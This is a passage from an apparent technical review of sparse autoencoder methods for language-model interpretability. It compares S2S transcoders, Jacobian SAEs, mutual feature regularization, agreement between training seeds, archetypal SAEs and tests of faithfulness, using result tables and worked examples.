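Predicting the next latents directly with a free matrix, without going through $\hat a^{(t+1)}$, worked poorly. The connections were more concentrated, but the KL divergence averaged 0.185 over eight models, compared with 0.048 for S2S. The matrix could learn the relationship between the two sets of latents even if the latents didn't describe the activations well.

### The comparison in one codebase

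Kaneko and colleagues reimplemented seven other methods and trained them on the same text, a billion tokens from OpenWebText. The TopK methods all had the same number of active latents. These are the results for GPT-2 Large, averaged over five seeds:

| Method | Predictability of next layer ($R^2$) | Output KL | Effect of removing top latents | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local SAE | 0.313 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 2.1 |
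| Local TopK SAE | 0.335 | 0.081 | 0.112 | – |
| End-to-end SAE | 0.345 | 0.049 | 0.191 | 8.4 |
| Crosscoder | 0.424 | 0.060 | 0.175 | – |
| CLT | 0.397 | 0.067 | 0.161 | 6.2 |
| One encoder shared by all layers | 0.286 | 0.095 | 0.079 | – |
| S2S | 0.600 | 0.046 | 0.229 | 3.2 |

The fourth column gives the increase in KL divergence after removing one to eight of the most active latents. A larger increase means these latents matter more to the output. S2S had the best result on every measure except training time, where the local SAE was faster. The ranking was much the same on the other seven models, though the end-to-end SAE had a lower KL divergence on Pythia-410M and a larger removal effect on Pythia-160M.

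The gain in predictability comes from the new target, not the extra training. A control with the same schedule that kept predicting the next activation in the second phase had an $R^2$ of 0.374. Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that such scores overlap with S2S's training objective, and they rely more on the removal and steering tests.

Another reason not to treat $R^2$ as a measure of matching latents is that it is computed on the encoders' values before TopK selects any of them. It measures how well a linear regression predicts the next encoder's values from the current encoder's values. Each encoder has 16 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, so these values normally contain all the information in the activation. The score therefore shows whether the next encoder reads directions that are easy to predict from the previous activation, not whether particular latents correspond.

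A second measure does concern individual latents. It uses the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}^{(t+1)} W_{\text{dec}}^{(t)}$, whose entries show how strongly each latent's decoder direction activates each latent at the next layer. For S2S, the five strongest connections of each latent made up 54.5 per cent of the total on average, compared with 32.7 per cent for end-to-end SAEs and 23.1 per cent for local SAEs. The measure favours transcoders because their decoders predict the next layer's activation. An SAE's decoder reconstructs the activation before that layer, so its matrix omits the layer's computation.

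The strongest connections between latents can form a path across layers. One latent for praise, such as "excellent performance", had a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17, while a latent for speech split into two. In a small test, a language model judged that 72 per cent of 50 S2S latents expressed the same concept as their strongest successor, compared with 48 per cent for end-to-end SAEs and 2 per cent for random pairs.

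All these results come from one team's implementations, and several need an independent check. End-to-end SAEs train directly on the output KL divergence, yet S2S, which uses it only at the last layer, scored better on seven of eight models. The end-to-end SAEs may have had too little training. An extra pass over the data barely changed their correspondence scores, but the published results for that extra pass don't include the KL divergence.

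Lowering the limit on active latents from 64 to 32 in the second phase gave an output KL of 0.046, while keeping it at 64 gave 0.058. Kaneko and colleagues argue that if the limit doesn't change, the transcoder can keep its first-phase solution without improving it. That could explain a lack of progress, but it's still surprising that a transcoder with twice as many active latents preserved the output less well.

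The concentration scores are surprisingly high even for local SAEs. In the 1,280 dimensions of GPT-2 Large, random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.02. Over 20,480 latents these values add up to more than 400, so five connections of strength 1 would make up only about 1 per cent of the total. Trained dictionaries are not random, and encoder rows can differ in length, so a score of 23 per cent is possible. But a few latents with very long encoder rows could produce a high score without any meaningful correspondence. A replication could rule this out by giving every row the same length.

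The steering results also depend on how one reads the units. The researchers adjusted each method to change the output by 0.05 nats per token and found that S2S had the largest effect in 15 of 16 model-task combinations. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, steering GPT-2 Large with S2S improved accuracy by 0.498. If that figure is a fraction, steering corrected about 81 of the 163 test questions, which is a very large effect for such a small change in the output. If it is in percentage points, the improvement is less than one question.

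### Sparse connections between two dictionaries

Accurate prediction doesn't require simple connections. S2S could predict a latent very well from twenty latents at the previous layer, each with a small influence. Jacobian SAEs, which Farnik, Lawson and colleagues introduced in 2025, target the number of connections instead. They train one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, and add a penalty on the derivatives of the output latents with respect to the input latents:

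$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2^2 + \lVert y - \hat y \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j} \left| \frac{\partial z_i^{\text{out}}}{\partial z_j^{\text{in}}} \right|.$$

TopK limits the number of active latents in both SAEs. The derivatives pass through the MLP, so for active latents they form the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{out}}\, J_{\text{MLP}}\, W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{in}}$, where $J_{\text{MLP}}$ contains the derivatives of the MLP's output with respect to its input. The concentration measure for S2S has no $J_{\text{MLP}}$ term because it uses only the transcoders' weights.

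For example, suppose the MLP copies a two-dimensional input, and the input dictionary has directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. An output dictionary with the same directions connects each output latent to one input latent, and the absolute derivatives add up to 2. If the output directions are instead $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$, each output latent depends on both input latents, and the sum is about 2.83. When all the latents are active, both dictionaries can reconstruct the output, but the first has a lower penalty.

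The penalty therefore selects pairs of dictionaries that make the MLP's computation look simple. Unlike S2S, which covers the whole model and ties its last layer to the output, a Jacobian SAE covers one MLP and has no output term in its loss, so it could find a very sparse connection between two latents that later layers don't use. Its derivatives are also local, so they may not capture what happens when a large change switches other latents on or off.

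## Making separate training runs agree

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random seeds usually share some latents but not others. The shared latents may be real features, and the rest accidents of training. Marks and colleagues turned this idea into a training method that rewards SAEs for learning similar latents.

### A test with known features

Marks and colleagues hypothesize that a feature learned by several SAEs is more likely to be a feature of the input, meaning one of the basic concepts that make up the data. A feature of the input is not necessarily a feature of the model, because the model may not use it.

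They tested the hypothesis on synthetic data made from 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, with 36 of them active in each example. They trained two TopK SAEs on 100 million examples. Each SAE had 512 latents and kept 36 active, matching the data exactly, which a researcher could not arrange for a real model.

For each latent, Marks and colleagues measured how similar it was to its match in the other SAE and to the closest true feature. The correlation between the two similarities was 0.625, so agreement between runs accounted for about 39 per cent of the variance in similarity to the true features.

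A cluster of rarely active latents weakened the correlation because the two SAEs agreed closely on them even though these latents resembled no true feature. Each run had either about 15 or about 5 of them per SAE. Marks and colleagues don't explain why the runs agreed on them. Training may push unneeded latents in a direction set by the data as a whole, such as away from its average, and that direction would be the same for every seed.

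The starting weights seemed to determine which runs had the larger cluster. Latents that never activated were often apparent in those runs within the first 100 training steps, so Marks and colleagues could detect those runs early and restart them with new weights. This raised the correlation to 0.668.

### Mutual feature regularization

Mutual feature regularization (MFR) combines these restarts with a penalty on disagreement. For $N$ SAEs training in parallel, with decoder matrices $W^{(1)}, \dots, W^{(N)}$ of $m$ latents each, the penalty is

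$$\frac{\alpha}{\binom{N}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \Big(1 - \mathrm{MMCS}\big(W^{(i)}, W^{(j)}\big)\Big), \qquad \mathrm{MMCS}\big(W^{(i)}, W^{(j)}\big) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{a=1}^{m} \max_b \cos\big(d_a^{(i)}, d_b^{(j)}\big).$$

Mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) is the average cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary. If three latents have nearest-neighbour similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the MMCS is 0.6 and the penalty is $0.4\alpha$.

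A high MMCS doesn't guarantee that two dictionaries match, because it averages over the features of only one of them. If one dictionary contains three copies of a direction and the other contains that direction and two perpendicular to it, the MMCS is 1 from the first to the second but only 0.33 from the second to the first. The reconstruction error discourages such duplicates, but the penalty doesn't.

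On the synthetic data, SAEs trained with MFR did not have the misleading cluster and recovered the true features better than ordinary SAEs. However, the penalty itself seems to contribute little, because adding it to the restarts changed the final reconstruction loss by only 2.4 per cent.

### Results on GPT-2 small and brain recordings

Marks and colleagues then trained ten SAEs, each with 3,072 latents, on the first MLP's output in GPT-2 small. They trained one with MFR and one without at each of five sparsity levels.

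| Active latents | Reconstruction loss, ordinary | Reconstruction loss, MFR | Cross-entropy loss, ordinary | Cross-entropy loss, MFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.00160 | 0.00132 | 10.798 | 10.121 |
| 12 | 0.00135 | 0.00121 | 10.300 | 9.782 |
| 18 | 0.00122 | 0.00116 | 9.742 | 9.367 |
| 24 | 0.00112 | 0.00114 | 10.505 | 10.136 |
| 30 | 0.00105 | 0.00114 | 10.527 | 9.624 |

Marks and colleagues report the largest improvement in reconstruction loss, 21.21 per cent, with six active latents. They divide the difference between the ordinary SAE's loss and the MFR loss by the MFR loss. As a share of the ordinary SAE's loss, the improvement is 17.5 per cent. With 24 and 30 active latents, MFR made reconstruction worse.

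The penalty covered all five MFR SAEs at once, which may explain this pattern. It pulls the sparsest SAE towards directions that the less sparse SAEs have found, which could help it, but also pulls the less sparse SAEs towards the sparsest one's directions, which could hurt them. Both effects could occur whether or not any of the directions are real features.

The cross-entropy losses improved at every sparsity level but were all very poor. The unmodified model's loss was 3.12, while guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give $\ln 50{,}257 \approx 10.82$. With the ordinary six-latent SAE inserted, GPT-2 predicted text about as badly as uniform guessing. The same SAE scores 94 per cent on loss recovered because removing the MLP's output raises the loss to 132.27.

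Short training probably explains much of this. These SAEs were trained on 2 million tokens, about a two-hundredth of what Braun and colleagues used on the same model. The improvement may come from faster learning early in training, in which case longer training would erase it.

On electroencephalography (EEG) data, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, the reconstruction loss fell by 1.8 per cent on average and by at most 6.67 per cent. At the highest number of active latents, it rose by 4.04 per cent. These SAEs were also trained on only 3.5 million tokens. Marks and colleagues suggest that EEG data may not contain superposed features, which the method is meant to separate.

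The results show that MFR can lower the loss of briefly trained SAEs. Neither dataset comes with a list of true features, so the claim that MFR finds more real features depends on the synthetic test.

### How many latents recur without a penalty

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose measured agreement between ordinary runs. They used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

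For TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP in Pythia-160M, 42 per cent of latents were shared between two seeds. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Some of the unshared latents matched latents in additional SAEs, but with nine seeds about 35 per cent of the Pythia latents still appeared in only one SAE. Larger dictionaries and more active latents lowered the agreement, and longer training raised it.

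Latents without a partner in the other run were harder to interpret on average, but many had clear meanings. One responded to definite articles and other common words in legal language, and a description of it predicted its activity with a score of 0.91 out of 1. Its closest match had a similarity of 0.27 and responded to punctuation and short connecting words.

These figures are much lower than the similarity between seeds that Braun and colleagues found for local SAEs, which Paulo and Belrose put at over 90 per cent. The main reason appears to be the type of SAE. Braun and colleagues used ReLU with an L1 penalty, and Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement for ReLU SAEs than for TopK ones at a similar sparsity. Dictionary size, another difference Paulo and Belrose mention, can't explain the Pythia result, since the SAEs of Braun and colleagues had 46,080 latents. The matching method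 also explains little, because nearest-neighbour matching gave nearly the same results as the Hungarian algorithm.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* provides a larger comparison. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, each with 16,384 latents, and counted how often each latent of one SAE reappeared in the others with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of runs and unstable if it does so in at most 5 per cent. They also compared several types of SAE:

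| Type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU SAEs agree most between seeds but reconstruct worst. Even the TopK SAE with half as many active latents explains more variance than they do. Choosing an SAE by its agreement between seeds could therefore mean choosing one that misses more of the activation. About 8 per cent of latents in TopK SAEs were still unstable after 10 billion tokens, so more training didn't remove the disagreement.

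Studies disagree about which type of SAE is most consistent across training runs. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that another study found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU ones, and that different numbers of dead latents may explain part of the conflict. ReLU SAEs also don't agree closely on every model. On CLIP, a model that relates images to text, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports an average decoder similarity of 0.525 between matched ReLU latents, or 0.496 when the matching uses activations instead of decoder weights.

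Seeds also matter for SAE Match, the layer-matching method by Balagansky and colleagues. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every Gemma Scope SAE started from the same seed. Latents with the same index still matched poorly between layers, so the shared seed did not keep them in the same order, but it may have made the dictionaries more alike. SAE Match might do worse when the SAEs for different layers are trained from different seeds.

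### Whether there is a single right dictionary

Even perfect agreement between seeds would apply to only one dictionary size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity by comparing SAEs of different sizes.

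Their first method, SAE stitching, adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. In a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents, one latent represented the phrase "make sure". Its closest counterparts in an SAE with 768 latents had a similarity of only about 0.3. When that latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.589, twice the increase for the larger one, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

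A larger dictionary may combine features as well as capture more of them. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. With nine latents, an SAE can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. The sparsity term favours the second dictionary, although its latents are not atomic.

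To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE broke a latent for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts chose the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time.

This is good evidence that the directions have interpretable structure. It's weaker evidence that the model has no separate Einstein feature, since a real feature's direction could overlap with those of related concepts. The meta-SAE also explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the dictionary size to suit the task. Agreement between runs is hard to interpret because every large SAE has the same incentive to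 learn "blue square", so all of them might learn it.

### C2R and the cost of absorption

Changing the loss can remove some of that incentive. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, propose a penalty to encourage cross-sample consistency. They use the term to mean that a feature keeps the same latent throughout a batch of tokens, not that training runs agree.

Let $Z_i$ be the list of latent $i$'s activations over a batch, and let $j(i)$ be the latent with the most similar decoder direction in the same SAE. The penalty is

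$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C2R}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \rho_i^2 \big( \lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_{j(i)} \rVert_2 \big), \qquad \rho_i = \max\big(0, \cos(d_i, d_{j(i)})\big).$$

A made-up batch of 100 tokens that start with "S", four of which are the word "short", shows why this discourages absorption. The "starts with S" and "short" features both have strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular. If the "short" latent absorbs the "starts with S" feature, it needs strength $\sqrt2$ on those four tokens, while the "starts with S" latent is active only on the other 96.

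| Solution | L1 penalty | Sum of the two norms |
|---|---|---|
| Separate features | $100 + 4 = 104$ | $\sqrt{100} + \sqrt{4} = 12$ |
| Absorption | $96 + 4\sqrt2 \approx 101.7$ | $\sqrt{96} + \sqrt{8} \approx 12.6$ |

L1 favours absorption, while the sum of norms favours separate features. The weight $\rho^2$ also favours separate features, since it is 0 for the perpendicular directions and 0.5 after absorption. But with only five "S" tokens, four of them "short", the sum of norms would be 4.2 for separate features and 3.8 for absorption, so only the weight would still favour separate features. Jin and colleagues found that the condition for their theoretical guarantee held in 88.1 per cent of the absorption cases they examined.

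They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Across five seeds, C2R lowered the absorption rate of BatchTopK SAEs from 0.191 to 0.066, with almost no change in how well they preserved the model's output. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, had an even lower rate, 0.036, but preserved the output slightly less well. C2R also reduced the average similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour from 0.33 to 0.10, although its penalty directly targets this similarity.

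C2R might make runs agree more by reducing absorption, since the latents that take over a general feature, and the words on which they do so, can differ between runs. This is untested, because Jin and colleagues used the five seeds to check their scores and did not compare the dictionaries. The penalty could also separate directions that really overlap. Superposition requires some overlap, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C2R may suppress distinct features with moderately similar directions.

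### Aligned Training

Brzozowski and Chung do measure agreement between seeds in *Aligned Training*. Their method adds no penalty. It requires every latent's encoder row $e_i$ and decoder column $d_i$ to satisfy $e_i \cdot d_i = 1$, by computing the encoder row from a freely trained vector $v_i$:

$$e_i = v_i + \frac{1 - v_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert_2^2}\, d_i.$$

For $d_i = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $v_i = (0.4, 0.3)$, the inner product is 0.48. The formula adds $0.52\, d_i$, which gives $e_i = (0.712, 0.716)$ and an inner product of 1. If the activation is $3d_i$ and the biases are zero, the latent's value is then 3, as an exact reconstruction requires. The encoder row $e_i$ can still have any component perpendicular to $d_i$, so the two need not be parallel.

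The motivation is that latents in ordinary SAEs form two groups, one with inner products near 1 and the other near 0. Latents with higher inner products tended to have closer counterparts in other SAEs (correlation 0.65) and were somewhat easier to interpret (correlation 0.32). *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also found two clearly separate groups, using the cosine between encoder and decoder.

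In tests on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, the constraint improved reconstruction at a given sparsity. It cut the share of dead latents in ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents from about 20 per cent to nearly zero. With 65,000 latents on Gemma, SAEs trained with the constraint from different seeds were closer to each other throughout training than ordinary SAEs were.

Some of this agreement may come from having fewer dead latents. A latent that stops learning early keeps a direction that depends largely on its random initialization, which lowers the average similarity between runs. Comparing only live latents would show how much the constraint affects their agreement.

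The constraint doesn't rule out absorption, and two aligned SAEs could agree perfectly on latents that show it. Let $s$ and $t$ be perpendicular unit vectors representing "starts with S" and "short". Suppose one latent has decoder $s$ and encoder $s - t$, and another has decoder $(s+t)/\sqrt2$ and encoder $\sqrt2\, t$. Each latent's encoder and decoder have an inner product of exactly 1. On the word "short", where the activation is $s + t$, the first latent doesn't activate and the second reconstructs that activation by itself.

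### Archetypal SAEs and their starting point

Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025, require each decoder direction to be a weighted average of fixed points taken from the data, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. A relaxed version allows a small deviation from that average. The fixed points usually come from k-means, which groups activations into clusters and returns the centre of each.

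Fel and colleagues reported that separate runs learned much more similar dictionaries. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung attribute this to the starting weights. The standard code gives every run the same cluster centres and sets each decoder direction to one of them, so the decoders start out identical, and the deviation limit keeps them close during training.

They tested this on features from the image model DINOv2 and on Pythia-160M. Distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity of matched latents, so lower values mean more agreement. Reconstruction is measured by $R^2$, the share of variance explained.

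| Training | DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 $R^2$ | Pythia distance | Pythia $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, shared cluster centres as start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

Ordinary TopK SAEs with the shared start agreed more across runs than the archetypal ones and reconstructed better. In another test, where both types started from random decoders, the average distance to the nearest neighbour after 50 million tokens was about 0.17 for TopK SAEs and 0.35 for archetypal SAEs. The restriction therefore made different runs converge more slowly.

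The second problem is the use of cosine similarity on activations whose average is far from zero. Suppose the average is $(10, 0, 0)$ and two latents point to $(10, 1, 0)$ and $(10, 0, 1)$. Their cosine similarity is $100/101 \approx 0.99$, but subtracting the average leaves $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, whose similarity is 0. On Pythia, this subtraction lowered the average similarity between cluster centres from 0.362 to 0.002. Fel and colleagues describe standardising the activations, which would have removed the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

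The tests cover one class of images, one layer of one language model and one set of training settings, so archetypal SAEs might do better elsewhere. Brzozowski and Chung also have a competing method. But the shared start is in the code, so it doesn't depend on these tests, and it alone makes the original comparison unfair.

### From agreement to truth

Agreement between runs is evidence that a feature is real only if real features recur more often than spurious ones. Suppose half of an SAE's latents are real, and a second run finds 80 per cent of the real ones and 10 per cent of the spurious ones. A latent that recurs is then real with probability $0.8/(0.8+0.1) \approx 0.89$. If a penalty or a shared initialization makes 95 per cent of both kinds recur, the runs agree more, but the probability falls to 0.5, the same as before the second run.

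The correlation of 0.625 that Marks and colleagues found came from SAEs trained without the penalty. It supports using agreement to judge latents, but it doesn't show that enforcing agreement makes them more accurate. Suppose one run has found a true feature exactly and another has found a direction 60 degrees away. The penalty is lowest when the two directions coincide, even if they coincide away from the true feature. If they meet halfway, they have a similarity of 1 to each other but only 0.87 to the true feature, so neither latent is correct. Reconstruction error may prevent this, but not where the training loss favours the wrong latent, as it does with absorption.

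Independent runs can also produce the same errors because they share the same loss, data and architecture, and training with more seeds would not expose these errors. Examples are the rarely active cluster in the synthetic test and composite latents like "blue square".

Agreement between runs reflects something the model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their training on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed. Automated descriptions of latents from the random model could still score well, so the failure showed up in the agreement between runs but not in those scores.

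Failure to recur is weaker evidence. In the invented example, a latent that doesn't recur is real with probability 0.18. If the real features are rare and only 30 per cent of them recur, the probability is 0.44. In GPT-2, unstable latents were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. Removing the unstable latents had little effect on the model's loss, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many. But a feature that matters only in rare situations would hardly change the average loss on ordinary text.

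Real features can also fail to recur because of their geometry. Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic dataset with 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but latents for those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The runs recovered roughly the same plane but divided it differently. In GPT-2, the individual directions of unstable latents also changed between seeds but together spanned much the same space. A method that keeps only recurring latents would discard such features, and a penalty that pushes runs to agree might make them all adopt the same arbitrary division.

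Selecting latents after training avoids the penalty's main problem, because the runs remain independent. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, initialized a new SAE with those most likely to recur, and trained it briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had more stable latents. Researchers could similarly test MFR by training two groups of SAEs, applying the penalty only within each group, and comparing latents between the groups. The penalty would not have directly enforced any gain in agreement between the groups, though errors common to all runs would still count as agreement.

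## Tests of whether the resulting features are more faithful

Papers on SAEs use "faithful" for at least four claims, each of which needs its own test: that the SAE preserves the model's output, that it preserves the activations at later layers, that its individual latents have the effects their descriptions predict, or that its latents are the units the model itself computes with.

### Four claims and their tests

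| Claim | Test | How an SAE can pass and fail the next claim |
|---|---|---|
| The SAE preserves the output | KL divergence or loss increase with the SAE inserted | It reaches the output through a direction the model doesn't use |
| The SAE preserves later activations | Downstream reconstruction error | One latent has absorbed part of another |
| Changing a latent has the predicted effect | Predict the effect, then remove or strengthen the latent | The latent combines two of the model's units |
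| The latents are the model's own units | No direct test in a real model; known features in synthetic data | – |

The end-to-end SAE that wrote to $a_3$ instead of $a_2$ got every prediction right but left $a_2$ missing at later layers.

Even if an SAE reconstructs every activation exactly, so that all later activations are exact too, a latent for "short" may have absorbed the "starts with S" feature. From the description of the "starts with S" latent, we would expect removing it to make the first letter of "short" harder for the model to name. But removing it changes nothing, because it was never active on that word.

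The earlier example illustrates the last step. An SAE has one latent for each combination of colour and shape, but the model represents the two separately. Removing the "blue square" latent makes both "blue" and "square" less likely, as its description predicts, although the model has no blue-square unit. An interchange test, which copies latent activations from one prompt into another, could reveal the problem. For example, the test might copy activations from a red circle into a blue square to change only the colour. Separate colour and shape latents allow this. With combination latents, copying can add "red circle" or remove "blue square", but no choice of latents to copy produces a red square.

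However, an SAE can satisfy a stronger claim without satisfying the weaker ones. The SAE that uses $a_3$ fails on later activations but passes a removal test. Subtracting its latent's contribution from the model's original activation changes the logit gap as predicted, because the later layers would respond to $a_3$ if it were nonzero. A removal test can therefore show that a model is sensitive to a direction without showing that the model uses it.

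### A certificate for the output

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive a statistical guarantee that concerns only the first claim. It is an upper limit on the original model's average loss on new text, calculated from measurements with an SAE inserted:

1. Run the model on calibration text and collect every latent that is among the $k$ strongest for some token. These latents form a pool.
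2. On separate text, measure the loss with the SAE inserted and restricted to the pool. Call this $\hat R_{\text{SAE}}$.
3. Measure $\hat\epsilon$, the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the model with the unrestricted SAE.
4. Measure $\hat\eta$, how often the SAE needs a latent from outside the pool.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the model's true average loss $R(M)$ then satisfies

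$$R(M) \le \hat R_{\text{SAE}} + \hat\epsilon + \Delta(\hat\eta + \mu), \qquad \mu = \frac{2\sqrt{\ln(3/\delta)} + \sqrt{\ln(6/\delta)}}{\sqrt{2N}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of test sequences, $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference between two losses, and $\mu$ allows for sampling error. Ordinary cross-entropy has no maximum, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal average the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution before computing the loss in bits.

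For an SAE at layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, the terms are 6.21 bits for the loss with the SAE, 0.92 for the difference and 0.05 for the pool. With 5,008 sequences, the margin for sampling error, $\Delta\mu$, adds 1.06 bits, which brings the limit to 8.24 bits. The model's measured loss was 5.30 bits.

| Model | Latents | Sequences | Measured loss | Limit without the SAE | Limit through the SAE | Strictest limit | Uniform guessing |
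|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 24,576 | 2,000 | 7.19 | 7.62 | 9.18 | 13.96 | 15.62 |
| Gemma 2B | 16,384 | 3,008 | 5.94 | 6.34 | 8.34 | 16.91 | 17.97 |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 5,008 | 5.30 | 5.59 | 8.24 | 16.46 | 16.97 |

The strictest limit allows for every possible pool of the same size. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that the limit without the SAE is always the tightest. They include the SAE to test whether it keeps enough information to give an informative limit, by which they mean one below the loss from uniform guessing.

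The guarantee assumes that the test sequences are independent samples from the text of interest, here 32-token extracts from English web pages. The model, the SAE and the pool must stay fixed during the test. The procedure also applies TopK to every SAE, even one trained with a different activation function, so an SAE may behave differently in the test than in normal use.

Beating uniform guessing is a weak test. Let $R_M$ be the model's loss and $R_S$ the loss with the SAE. The average difference between them is at least $R_S - R_M$, so the limit is at least $2R_S - R_M$. If we ignore the pool and sampling terms and assume the SAE never improves the loss, the SAE passes whenever $R_S$ is less than halfway from $R_M$ to the loss of uniform guessing. For Llama 3 8B, the halfway point is 11.1 bits, so an SAE could add up to 5.8 bits to the loss and still pass. Adding 5.8 bits makes the typical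 smoothed probability of the correct token 57 times smaller.

Something like this happened at layer 20, where the SAE passed with 450,000 sequences although the model's top prediction stayed the same on only 36 per cent of tokens. The differences in loss can also cancel within a sequence, because the method averages them over the sequence's 32 tokens before taking the absolute value.

At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 of Llama 3 8B, no amount of test text would have been enough. The layer 4 SAE raised the loss to 15.7 bits, almost as high as the loss from uniform guessing. The local SAE of Braun and colleagues at layer 6 of GPT-2 small added only about 0.2 bits, so the imposed TopK or some other mismatch may partly explain the high loss. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also tracked the errors through later layers. Errors from layers 4 and 8 grew sharply, while those from layers 24, 28 and 30 hardly grew.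 In GPT-2 small, the certificate barely depended on the layer.

Another test kept all the activation values but paired each with a different latent's decoder direction, using the same random shuffle throughout. The loss difference rose substantially in all three models, so the learned pairing of activations and directions matters. But shuffling would also ruin an uninterpretable dictionary, so, as the paper points out, this result isn't evidence that the latents are meaningful.

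The experiments don't compare training objectives. End-to-end training should improve the certificate, because the loss increase enters the limit twice. The gap Braun and colleagues found at similar L0 in layer 6 of GPT-2 small would lower the limit by about 0.4 bits, compared with a sampling margin of 1.5 bits for 2,000 sequences. A lower limit would not be evidence about individual latents.

### What activates a latent and what the latent does

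Descriptions of latents usually come from the text that activates them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues measure the effect on the output separately. For each context $c$ in which latent $j$ is active, they run the later layers on the SAE's reconstruction with and without that latent, and subtract the logits to get an effect $e_j^{(c)}$. Using the reconstruction in both runs keeps the SAE's own error out of the comparison. They then measure how well the effects agree in direction over $n$ contexts:

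$$C_j = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{c \ne c'} \cos\big(e_j^{(c)}, e_j^{(c')}\big).$$

If removing a latent lowers only the logit of "France" in each of four contexts, $C_j$ is 1. If removing it lowers only one logit in each context, and a different one each time ("apple", "car", "ring" and "chair"), $C_j$ is 0. If removing it lowers only the logit of "France" in two contexts and raises only that logit in the other two, $C_j$ is about −0.33.

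The tests used two groups of latents from three kinds of locally trained SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Pointer-like latents were active on at least 90 per cent of the prompts in a task whose answer depends on the prompt, such as copying an earlier word or applying a made-up rule. Value-like latents came from RAVEL, where a trained mask had selected them for changing a city's country.

The pointer-like latents clearly mattered. In one task, the model had to find trigger words in the prompt and give the matching label. Removing nine TopK latents together cut its accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6 per cent on average. But few latents in either group had a consistent effect:

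| Latents | Number analysed | One consistent direction | Effects spanning a few directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 |
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 |

This makes sense for pointer-like latents. A latent that helps copy a word should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its function can stay the same even though its effect on the output differs between prompts.

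The simple formula for causal similarity in "Deciding whether two latents are the same feature" is based on the assumption that the later layers act as one fixed linear map $J$. If they did, every effect would be a multiple of $Jd_j$ and every latent would have one consistent direction, but only 25 of the 10,632 value-like latents had one.

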